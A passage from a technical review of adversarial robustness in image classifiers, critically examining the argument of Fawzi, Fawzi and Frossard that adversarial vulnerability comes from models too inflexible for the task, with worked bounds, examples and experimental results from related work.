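# Classifier robustness and model flexibility: whether adversarial vulnerability comes from models too simple for the task, and whether larger models are more robust

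## Robustness, flexibility and task difficulty defined

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier's answer stays the same under adversarial perturbations, which are slight changes made to the input in order to alter that answer. Modern neural networks label most unaltered photographs correctly, yet perturbations that people can hardly see cause them to make mistakes. Researchers disagree about why. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposes that the available models are too inflexible for the difficulty of the task, which suggests that more flexible models would be more robust.

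Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues revealed the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They experimented on AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a given photograph, they searched for the smallest change that would make AlexNet output a label they had chosen. In their best-known example, AlexNet labels a series of pictures correctly, but labels them all as ostriches after barely visible changes. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If this is a root-mean-square change, the measure they used in their other experiments, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

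Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the same researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range. People could hardly read the noisy digits, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. Some of these perturbations also fooled other networks trained on entirely different images, so chance effects in a single training run cannot fully explain the vulnerability.

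### Risk, average robustness and robust accuracy

Fawzi and colleagues work with two classes and a function f whose sign gives the label. The risk of f is the probability that it mislabels an unperturbed input:

R(f) = P( sign f(x) ≠ y(x) ),

where y(x) is the true label of x. For robustness they take the length of the shortest perturbation that flips the sign of f at x, write it Δ_adv(x; f), and average it over the inputs:

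ρ_adv(f) = E[ Δ_adv(x; f) ].

This average robustness is the mean distance from an input to the nearest point that f labels differently. It does not depend on the true labels.

Because of that omission, a constant classifier, which answers "cat" whatever the picture, has unlimited robustness on this measure, since no perturbation can change its answer. Yet with two equally common classes its risk is one half, which is no better than guessing. Nearly every kind of model includes constant functions, so the statement that some kind of model "cannot be robust" is almost always false as it stands. The more interesting claim is that no model of that kind can be robust and also have low risk.

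A milder version of the same problem appears in the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. With a light penalty, the test error was 7.4% and the average distortion needed to defeat the classifier was 0.062. An extreme penalty raised the distortion to 0.14 but also raised the error to 20%. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units had an error of 1.54%, but the distortion needed to defeat it was 0.065, hardly more than for the lightly penalised linear model.

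Most later work reports robust accuracy instead. Ideally, this is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to a fixed size. In practice, it is the share still labelled correctly under the strongest attack tried. The constant classifier scores only 10% on this measure when there are ten equally common classes. A related measure, the attack success rate, is the share of correctly labelled inputs that the classifier mislabels after an attack.

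Average robustness and robust accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A labels every input correctly, and each input lies at distance 1 from the nearest point where the model's label changes. Model B is also fully accurate, but this distance is 0.1 for half its inputs and 3.9 for the other half. B has twice the average robustness of A, but against perturbations of size 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. A theorem about ρ_adv therefore does not directly predict a benchmark score.

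### The size of a perturbation

We need a norm, a rule for measuring length, to say whether a perturbation is small. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on it still lets an attacker change every pixel slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for the ℓ∞ norm on the grounds that digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, and a sensible classifier should ignore differences finer than that precision.

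The most common test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The usual ℓ∞ limit on it is 8/255, about 3% of the range of each pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses that limit alongside an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and uses an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow quite different attacks. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single number by half its range if the others stay unchanged.

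Researchers chose these limits to keep the true label unchanged, but on CIFAR-10 the label sometimes changes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated, from a small sample, that roughly 10% of adversarial images at 8/255 no longer fit their original label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks of this strength are unrealistic, since even simple detectors pick out the altered images almost every time, and that findings on such small images do not carry over to larger ones. Both points make robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 a weaker measure of practical security, but they matter less when comparing small and large models, which are tested under the same limit.

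### Why an attack gives only an upper estimate

Average robustness depends on the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision on each input. An attack searches for such a perturbation. Any it finds is at least as long as the shortest one, and if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Attacks therefore give upper estimates of both ρ_adv and robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Mathematical certificates give lower estimates, but these are often far below the true values.

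A classifier's accuracy can be much lower under attack than on unperturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same CIFAR-10 network against progressively stronger attacks. It labelled 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

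Some models also defeat particular attacks without being robust. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, the number that training reduces. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the input would raise the loss fastest. When a network is extremely confident, its gradient can be so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, but it restored the gradient and sharply lowered the measured robustness.

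Their remedy was AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in a fixed sequence and needs no manual tuning. One of the four uses no gradients. They applied it to more than 50 published models and, in nearly every case, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack and excludes designs that merely obstruct gradients. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it at the 8/255 limit. If larger models are harder to attack for reasons such as obstructed gradients, a weak attack will show robustness rising with size even though it has not.

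### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts the parameters θ of a model, the numbers that it learns, so as to make the average loss L on unperturbed examples small. Nothing in that objective refers to the neighbourhood of an example. Adversarial training changes the objective itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

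The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the current model's loss. The trainer then chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average, which is the outer minimization. If the loss is small for every permitted δ, no permitted attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But this guarantee depends on how accurately the inner problem is solved, and no one can solve it exactly for neural networks.

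The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss despite its name. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. It then moves each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value beyond the limit back within it, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, then updated the network on the attacked images. The attack has to be run again on every batch because the network keeps changing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a round of training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

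### Flexibility and difficulty

A model class is the set of functions that a given kind of model can represent, such as all linear classifiers. Flexibility is how rich that set is, and different studies measure it differently. For polynomial classifiers, the natural measure is the degree. For neural networks, flexibility is usually called capacity, and the measure may be the depth (the number of layers), the width (the number of units or filters in each layer) or the total number of parameters.

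These measures do not increase at the same rate. The smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has depth 28, a width factor of 4 and 6 million parameters. Raising the depth to 82 gives 20 million parameters. Keeping the depth at 28 and raising the width factor to 12 gives 53 million, because the number of connections between two layers grows with the product of their widths. "Three times larger" can therefore describe very different networks. The difference seems to matter for robustness too. When Fawzi and colleagues compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, adding a second layer made them clearly more robust, while widening a one-layer network had barely any effect. A finding about parameter count therefore does not settle a claim about depth, or the reverse.

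Fawzi and colleagues define task difficulty by distinguishability, which is how far apart the two classes of input are, measured in a way that depends on the kind of model. For linear classifiers, it is the distance between the average inputs of the two classes. For quadratic classifiers, it is the distance between two matrices that record how pairs of pixels vary together in each class. The smaller the distance, the harder the task. If two classes have nearly the same average image but quite different relations between pixels, the task is hard for linear models and may be much easier for quadratic ones. A task can be hard in this sense even when errors are rare, because a linear classifier may separate two classes perfectly by a tiny difference in their averages. The paper's theorem concerns such cases, where low risk forces low robustness.

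### Three claims about flexibility

The claim that vulnerability comes from insufficient flexibility can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Saying that a model is too simple for a task can mean that its model class contains no classifier that is both robust and accurate. This impossibility claim covers every function in the class, however it is trained, so it generally takes a proof to establish and a single counterexample to refute. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is an argument of this type.

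It can also mean that the class contains a robust and accurate classifier but training does not find it, which is a claim about learning. Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed the near-linear behaviour of networks, drew the distinction early. A network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function if that layer has enough units, including functions that resist perturbation, but standard training does not require the network to learn such a function. Their argument is sound, but it does not establish whether a network of a particular size has enough units.

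Finally, the scaling claim is that, among the models people actually train, larger ones are more robust. This is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the training method, the data and the strength of the attack.

The impossibility claim and the claim that larger models are more robust do not imply each other. If a larger model class contains every function in a smaller one, its best robust and accurate classifier is at least as good as the best in the smaller class. But training may not find the best classifier, so a larger model can be less robust than a smaller one even where the impossibility claim holds for the smaller one. A rise in robustness with size also does not show that small models were incapable of it, because large networks may simply be easier to train.

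An experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows how hard the claims are to separate in practice. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every input, although standard training could make the same networks accurate. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, and they may well be right. But one would expect the same outcome if no network of that size could be both robust and accurate, or if one could but the training procedure missed it. Fawzi and colleagues met the same ambiguity when all their classifiers proved fragile at telling aeroplanes from cars. They proposed either a more flexible family of classifiers or a better training algorithm, and thought a better algorithm was possible because their theoretical limit for quadratic classifiers left room for improvement.

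## The argument that inflexible classifiers cannot be robust on hard tasks

Szegedy and colleagues thought the high nonlinearity of deep networks might explain their vulnerability. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) concluded almost the opposite in *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, attributing vulnerability to low flexibility. This idea is related to the near-linearity explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. The longer *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, revised for the journal *Machine Learning* in 2017, contains the proofs and experiments behind the flexibility argument.

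The argument first derives an upper bound on the average robustness of any classifier of a given kind with a given risk. Because the bound covers the whole model class, no training method can produce a classifier that exceeds it. The argument then infers that more flexible classifiers should be more robust, because the bound is low for linear classifiers and higher for quadratic ones. The mathematics is sound apart from a small error, but the inference is much weaker than it looks.

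### From a score to a distance

Robustness is about distances, but the output f(x) of a classifier is only a score whose sign gives the label. Multiplying f by 1,000 changes every score but leaves every label, and therefore every distance to a change of label, as it was. Fawzi and colleagues connect the two with what they call assumption (A). It requires constants τ > 0 and γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1, such that for every input x

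dist(x, S₋) ≤ τ · max(0, f(x))^γ and dist(x, S₊) ≤ τ · max(0, −f(x))^γ.

Here S₊ is the set of points with a score of zero or more, S₋ is the set with a score of zero or less, and dist is the Euclidean distance to the nearest point of the set. The assumption requires any input with a score close to zero to lie close to a point where the label changes. It excludes the constant classifier, because that classifier gives every point the same label.

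Many functions satisfy (A). Stanisław Łojasiewicz established inequalities of this form in 1961, and they hold for all analytic functions on a closed and bounded region. Piecewise linear functions, including the many neural networks built from rectified linear units, satisfy (A) with γ = 1. But the ceiling depends on the value of τ, which can be unknown even when τ is known to exist.

For any classifier that satisfies (A), Lemma 4.1 of the paper gives the general ceiling:

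ρ_adv(f) ≤ 4^(1−γ) · τ · ( p₁E₁[f] − p₋₁E₋₁[f] + 2‖f‖∞R(f) )^γ.

The two classes have labels 1 and −1 and make up shares p₁ and p₋₁ of the inputs. E₁[f] and E₋₁[f] are the average scores within each class, ‖f‖∞ is the largest absolute score, and R(f) is the risk.

The proof sorts the inputs into four groups, according to their true class and the label that f gives them. In every group, (A) bounds the distance to a change of label by τ|f(x)|^γ. Since γ is at most 1, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of these powers is at most the power of the average, and adding up the four groups introduces a factor of 4^(1−γ). This leaves the average of |f(x)| inside the brackets. For a correctly labelled input, |f(x)| is f(x) in class 1 and −f(x) in class −1, and these are the quantities whose averages appear in the lemma. For a mislabelled input the sign is wrong, and correcting it adds 2|f(x)|,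 which is at most 2‖f‖∞. Mislabelled inputs make up a share R(f) of all inputs, so the total correction is at most 2‖f‖∞R(f).

The factor 4^(1−γ) is unnecessary. Applying Jensen's inequality once to all the inputs, rather than separately to each group, gives the same result without it. Removing the factor leaves the ceiling unchanged for linear classifiers, for which γ = 1, but halves it for quadratic ones.

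According to the lemma, a classifier with low risk can have high average robustness only if its scores for the two classes are far apart relative to how fast the score changes. This condition depends on the classifier f. For two model classes, Fawzi and colleagues replaced the scores with a property of the data alone, to express the condition in terms of the task's difficulty.

### Linear classifiers

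A linear classifier has the form f(x) = wᵀx + b. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, called the intercept. The boundary between its two labels is a flat plane, and the distance from x to that plane is exactly |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Assumption (A) therefore holds with τ = 1/‖w‖₂ and γ = 1. Let M be the length of the longest input. When the two classes are equally common and b = 0, Theorem 5.2 states that

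ρ_adv(f) ≤ ½ ‖E₁[x] − E₋₁[x]‖₂ + 2M·R(f),

where E₁[x] and E₋₁[x] are the average inputs of the two classes. The distance between these averages is the distinguishability of the task for linear classifiers. With a non-zero intercept the error term doubles to 4M·R(f), and unequal classes add a further term, M|p₁ − p₋₁|.

The result has a simple geometric explanation. Suppose a plane separates the two classes without error. The points of class 1 all lie on one side, so their average distance from the plane equals the distance from their average point to the plane. The same is true of class −1 on the other side. The sum of these two distances is at most the distance between the two average points, so with classes of equal size, the average distance over all inputs is at most half of that. If the class averages nearly coincide, the inputs must therefore lie close to the plane on average, even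 though it separates them perfectly.

Fawzi and colleagues argue that the class averages nearly coincide in many vision tasks because objects of the same class vary so much in position, size and shape. Averaging thousands of photographs of either aeroplanes or cars, for example, gives a blur.

However, as Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version, people usually apply a linear classifier to features computed from the image, for instance by the early layers of a network, rather than directly to pixels. The theorem then applies to distances between features, which do not translate easily into distances between images, so it gives no useful limit on the robustness of the whole system.

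### Quadratic classifiers

The quadratic classifiers in the paper have the form f(x) = xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixel values, where the symmetric matrix A holds the weights. A must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, since otherwise f would give every input the same label. The largest positive and the largest negative eigenvalue may differ in size by at most a factor K. The score now grows with the square of distance, so (A) holds with γ = ½, and the ceiling in Theorem 6.2 contains a square root:

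ρ_adv(f) ≤ 2 √( K‖p₁C₁ − p₋₁C₋₁‖_* + 2M²K·R(f) ).

C₁ and C₋₁ are the second-moment matrices of the two classes. The entry in row i and column j of each matrix is the average product of pixels i and j over that class. The distinguishability for quadratic classifiers is the size of the difference between the two matrices, measured by the nuclear norm ‖·‖_*, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The published formula has M where the proof requires M², but this makes no difference in the paper's experiments because every image there has length 1.

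If the second-moment matrices are nearly equal, every quadratic classifier of this form with low risk has low robustness. If they differ widely, the theorem does not rule out a quadratic classifier that is both accurate and robust, even when the average images are too similar for any accurate linear classifier to be robust.

### Telling vertical lines from horizontal ones

Fawzi and colleagues built a small task in which the difference between the two kinds of classifier is easy to calculate. In its smallest version, each image is 2 by 2 pixels. Images in class 1 contain a vertical line and images in class −1 a horizontal line, with the line at brightness 1 and the background at 0. They then added a small number a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtracted it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. With a = 0.05, the four pixels of a vertical image add up to 2.2 and those of a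 horizontal image to 1.8. A classifier can therefore use either the orientation of the line, which a person would notice, or the overall brightness, which a person would probably miss.

Linear classifiers cannot detect the orientation. If a were zero, the two classes would have the same average image, a uniform grey, and no plane could separate them. With a = 0.05, a linear classifier that adds up the pixels and compares the total with 2 makes no errors. An attacker can defeat it by darkening each of the four pixels of a vertical image by 0.05, a perturbation of length √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. No error-free linear classifier is more robust, because the class averages differ by 0.1 in each of four pixels, which puts them 0.2 apart, and the theorem limits robustness to half that distance.

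Number the pixels x₁ and x₂ down the left column and x₃ and x₄ down the right. The quadratic classifier

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄

gives exactly 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal lines. It is easier to see why after factoring it into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), the product of the differences along the two diagonals. For a vertical line both differences have the same sign, and for a horizontal line they have opposite signs. Brightening or darkening the whole image changes neither difference. To change the label, an attacker has to bring one of the differences from 1 (or −1) to zero. The cheapest way is to move two pixels by 0.5 each, which gives a perturbation of length 1/√2, or about 0.71.

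The quadratic classifier's robustness is seven times that of the best accurate linear classifier, and almost the highest any accurate classifier could achieve. Each vertical image lies about 1.43 from the nearest horizontal one, and the boundary has to pass between them, so the average distance to the boundary cannot exceed about 0.714. As *a* shrinks towards zero, the linear classifier stays perfectly accurate but its robustness also falls towards zero, while the quadratic classifier's robustness stays at about 0.71.

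Fawzi and colleagues conclude that average robustness measures the strength of the concept a classifier has learned. In this task, brightness is a weak concept because it is easy to disturb, although it is enough for accurate classification. Orientation is a strong concept. Linear classifiers cannot be robust on this task, but slightly more flexible ones can.

### Why tests with random noise miss the problem

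The same paper explains why a fragile classifier can appear robust. Let ρ_unif,ε be the average length at which a perturbation in a random direction changes the label with probability ε. For a linear classifier on inputs with d dimensions, and for ε below 1/12, Theorem 5.3 states that

C₁√d · ρ_adv ≤ ρ_unif,ε ≤ C₂√d · ρ_adv,

with C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε). At ε = 1% these constants are about 0.31 and 1.07, so robustness to random noise exceeds adversarial robustness by a factor of roughly √d. Only the part of the noise that points straight towards the plane can change the label, and in d dimensions a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√d of its length in any one direction.

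The prediction agrees well with Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on real images. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the ratio should lie between about 9 and 30. The measured ratio for their linear classifier was 0.97 to 0.08, or about 12. For colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the ratio should lie between about 17 and 59, and the measured ratio was about 24. They found gaps of similar size for quadratic and cubic classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

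*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve very little. It also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation only within a random subspace of m dimensions, for whom the factor falls from √d to √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the worst-case one, and it may still be hard to see.

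The √d gap holds for every linear classifier, robust or fragile. It explains why classifiers with very low adversarial robustness can withstand a lot of random noise, but not why their adversarial robustness is low. The paper uses distinguishability to explain that.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

To test whether the argument extends to real data, Fawzi and colleagues trained five support vector machines (SVMs) on each of two tasks. An SVM is trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. Its boundary can be a plane or, with a kernel function, a curved surface. The five were a linear SVM, a quadratic one, a cubic one and two with radial basis function (RBF) kernels. An RBF classifier computes its score by adding up smooth bumps centred on training images, and narrower bumps make it more flexible.

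One task was to tell the handwritten digit 4 from the digit 5, with 2,000 training images, each shifted at random by up to three pixels. The other was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1,000 training images. The researchers scaled every image to length 1. For comparison, they measured the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The robustness figures come from an attack on the training images, so they are upper estimates.

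| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Wide RBF | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Narrow RBF | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
| Distance between classes | | 0.72 | | 0.39 |

The results on the digits fit the argument well. Robustness rises from the linear to the quadratic to the cubic classifier, and from the wide RBF to the narrow one. An attacker can defeat the linear classifier with a perturbation one ninth as long as the distance between the classes, but needs one four ninths as long to defeat the narrow RBF.

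If the two digits are equally common, no linear classifier that labels all the training images correctly can have a robustness above 0.14, which is half the distance between the class averages. The quadratic, cubic and narrow RBF classifiers made no training errors and had measured robustness of 0.19, 0.24 and 0.32. Unless the attack badly overestimated their robustness, they are more robust than any equally accurate linear classifier could be.

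On the photographs, all five classifiers have a robustness between 0.03 and 0.06, at most about 15% of the distance between the classes. The quadratic classifier makes far fewer errors than the linear one but, by the rounded figures, is slightly less robust. The narrow RBF is the most robust, but its 0.06 only equals the upper limit for linear classifiers on this task.

Fawzi and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that the photographs are a harder task, and that none of the five classifiers captured what distinguishes an aeroplane from a car. Distinguishability is indeed lower for the photographs on both measures. But if a low figure is always taken to mean that the task needed a more flexible classifier, no experiment of this kind could count against the theory. Testing it would require an independent measure of how much flexibility a task needs, and the only candidate in the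 paper is the ceiling itself.

The experiments measure robustness on the training images, which also limits what they can establish. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image makes no errors on the training set, and a perturbation has to cover at least half the distance to the nearest image of the other class before the label can change. Its robustness on the training images would therefore be at least 0.36 for the digits and about 0.2 for the photographs, higher than that of any of the five SVMs. So sufficiently flexible classifiers can be robust on these training images, but the experiments do not address whether such a classifier would also be accurate and robust on new photographs.

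### Depth and width in convolutional networks

Fawzi and colleagues also tested neural networks, which their theorems on linear and quadratic classifiers do not cover. They trained convolutional networks with one, two and three layers of 50 filters each on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They stopped training early where necessary so that all three had an error of about 35%. This was sensible, because networks that differ in accuracy can differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to depth. They measured the length of the perturbation relative to that of the image.

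Adding a third layer improved robustness far less than adding a second, and increasing the number of filters in a one-layer network from 10 to 100 made barely any difference. Even the best of these networks was not really robust, since perturbations of no more than about 3% of the image's length were enough to change its answer.

Fawzi and colleagues also compared two much deeper networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 (16 layers) and VGG-19 (19 layers). Both had a relative robustness of 0.003. They conclude that extra layers make a shallow network more robust but have little effect once it is deep enough.

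This is only weak support for the flexibility argument. Adding filters makes a network more flexible by any ordinary measure, so if flexibility generally brought robustness, wider networks should be more robust too. Depth may be the kind of flexibility that matters, as degree is for polynomials, but the theorems don't imply this. The gain from depth also seems to stop while the networks are still fragile. Tabacof and Valle did not find even this gain. In their experiment, described in Akhtar and Mian's (2018) survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a weak, shallow classifier was as susceptible as a strong, deep one.

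### A ceiling is not an achievement

The step from the theorems to the general explanation depends on comparing two upper bounds on robustness. A low bound rules out classifiers that are both robust and accurate, but a high bound does not show that such classifiers exist. The 2015 versions of the work suggest that adversarial examples are harder to find for more flexible classifiers. In the corresponding passage of the journal version, Fawzi and colleagues suggest only that robust classifiers exist in flexible model classes. They add that their result does not imply that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one.

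The line example illustrates the difference between these two claims. Suppose a classifier squares the total brightness of the four pixels, then subtracts the square of the difference between the left and right columns and the square of the difference between the top and bottom rows. This is a quadratic classifier covered by the theorem, with K = 1. For a = 0.05 it gives 2.2² − 2² = 0.84 for vertical lines and 1.8² − 2² = −0.76 for horizontal ones, so it makes no errors. But its score depends on brightness, and darkening the two background pixels of a vertical image by 0.05 each, a perturbation of length 0.07, brings the score to zero. This classifier is less robust than the best linear one, which needed a perturbation of 0.1, and one-tenth as robust as the quadratic classifier that uses orientation. Both quadratic classifiers are perfectly accurate, so training for accuracy alone does not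 favor the robust one.

A more basic problem with the quadratic ceilings is that they are too high to constrain anything on real data. Fawzi and colleagues calculated ceilings of 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs. Any classifier that labels all the training images correctly must change its label somewhere on the straight line between an image and the nearest image of the other class. Its average robustness therefore cannot exceed the distance between the classes, which is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. This limit is lower than the quadratic ceilings and applies however flexible the classifier is. Removing the unnecessary factor from Lemma 4.1 would halve the ceilings to about 0.7 and 0.44, which is still roughly the distance between the classes. The calculation also assumes K = 1, the most favourable value, and any larger K would raise the ceilings.

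On the photographs, the ceiling is 0.06 for linear classifiers and 0.87 for quadratic ones. This gap may largely reflect how loose the quadratic bound is, so it does not show that quadratic classifiers can be more robust. The theorem is consistent with a robustness of either 0.03 or 0.3 for the best accurate quadratic classifier on that task.

Even the linear bound is looser on these data than it first appears. The figures of 0.14 and 0.06 leave out the error term, so they apply only to linear classifiers that make no errors. The linear SVMs mislabelled 4.8% of the training digits and 14.5% of the training photographs. For images of length 1, these errors add at least 0.10 and 0.29, which raises the bounds to about 0.24 and 0.35. The measured robustness was far lower, at 0.08 and 0.04, so the theorem does not explain why the linear SVMs were as fragile as they were.

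The journal version also proposes a formal test, which certifies a classifier as not robust if its ceiling is below a tenth of the distance between the classes. The test treats perturbations up to that length as too small to change an image's true class. The thresholds are 0.072 for the digits and 0.039 for the photographs. The ceilings for linear classifiers exceed these thresholds on both tasks, even without the error term. By this standard, the theorem does not show that accurate linear classifiers are fragile on either task, although it does limit how robust they can be.

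Fawzi and colleagues also name a better training algorithm as an alternative to more flexibility. They thought it possible because of the quadratic ceiling, so the looseness of that ceiling weakens the case for it too. But the case for more flexibility depends on the same ceiling and is no stronger. An SVM chooses its boundary by the margin on the training set, and with a curved kernel it measures that margin in a transformed space, not between the images themselves. Its objective does not include the average distance to the boundary in pixel space.

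The theory also gives no ceiling for deep networks, the models that prompted it. That would require explicit values of τ and γ, and Fawzi and colleagues leave finding them as an open problem. For piecewise linear networks γ is 1, so the missing quantity is τ. Its reciprocal is the slowest rate at which the score may grow as an input moves away from the boundary. A network whose score is nearly flat over long stretches needs a very large τ, and the lemma may then give it a high ceiling simply because the assumption constrains the network so little.

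Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, later derived a bound that covers every classifier, including deep networks, but it relies on assumptions about how the data are generated and does not involve flexibility. That year, Akhtar and Mian listed low flexibility as one of several explanations that did not fit together well, and saw no consensus among researchers about which was right.

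## The argument that a robust classifier must be more complex than an accurate one

Fawzi and colleagues' upper bounds on the robustness of simple classifiers do not show that more complex classifiers do better. Other researchers have claimed more directly that, for certain tasks, a simple classifier can be accurate and robust classifiers exist, but every robust classifier is more complex than the simple one. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early form of this argument when they concluded that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbation.

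### How small changes add up

Take a linear score wᵀx over n pixel values, and an attacker who may change each value by at most ε. A perturbation η changes the score by wᵀη. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, so that η = −ε sign(w). The score then falls by

ε( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| ) = εmn,

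where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, which is why the linear classifiers of Fawzi and colleagues withstood noise so much better than attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. This needs qualifying because the evidence for the correct class, like the effect of the attack, is a sum over n pixels and can grow just as fast. If each pixel contributes evidence s on average, in the same units as ε, the attack succeeds when ε is larger than s, however many pixels there are. The number of pixels matters because it determines how weak each pixel's evidence can be while the classifier remains accurate. Chance variation in the sum grows only with √n, so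 thousands of pixels that are each almost uninformative about the label can together give a reliable answer. An attacker can still change that answer by shifting every pixel slightly.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on real data with logistic regression, a linear classifier. They trained it to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 with an error of 1.6%, but changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error to 99%. That is a large change for a photograph, but these digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them. The same one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, made a deeper network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers argue that deep networks share the weakness of linear models because designers build them from nearly linear components, which are easy to train.

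RBF networks are much less linear. A shallow one gives a class a high probability only near a learned centre. Under the same attack it mislabelled 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unperturbed digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when they are fooled, but the shallow network is not immune by the usual measure, robust accuracy. The researchers also describe RBF networks as low-capacity models, so this example is evidence for a different shape of function rather than a richer model class. When they tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, every model that responded nonlinearly enough to resist perturbation had a high error even on its training data. That error could be due to a failure of training as easily as a lack of capacity.

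### The objection from less linear classifiers

Less linear classifiers are often no more robust than linear ones, which counts against linearity as the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as generally accepted. But in Fawzi and colleagues' experiment on aeroplanes and cars, the quadratic and cubic classifiers were about as fragile as the linear one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that vulnerability does not come from any specific model class, because standard training on specially altered images gave them much more robust networks.

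*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the linearity assumption. A network of rectified linear units divides the input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held exactly, the network would behave as a single linear function around an image and its adversarial version. The test found many regions between the two, and more in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's fundamental assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but a score can still change almost steadily across many regions if neighbouring regions have similar slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation requires only this weaker property for small changes to add up.

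### Separating boxes instead of points

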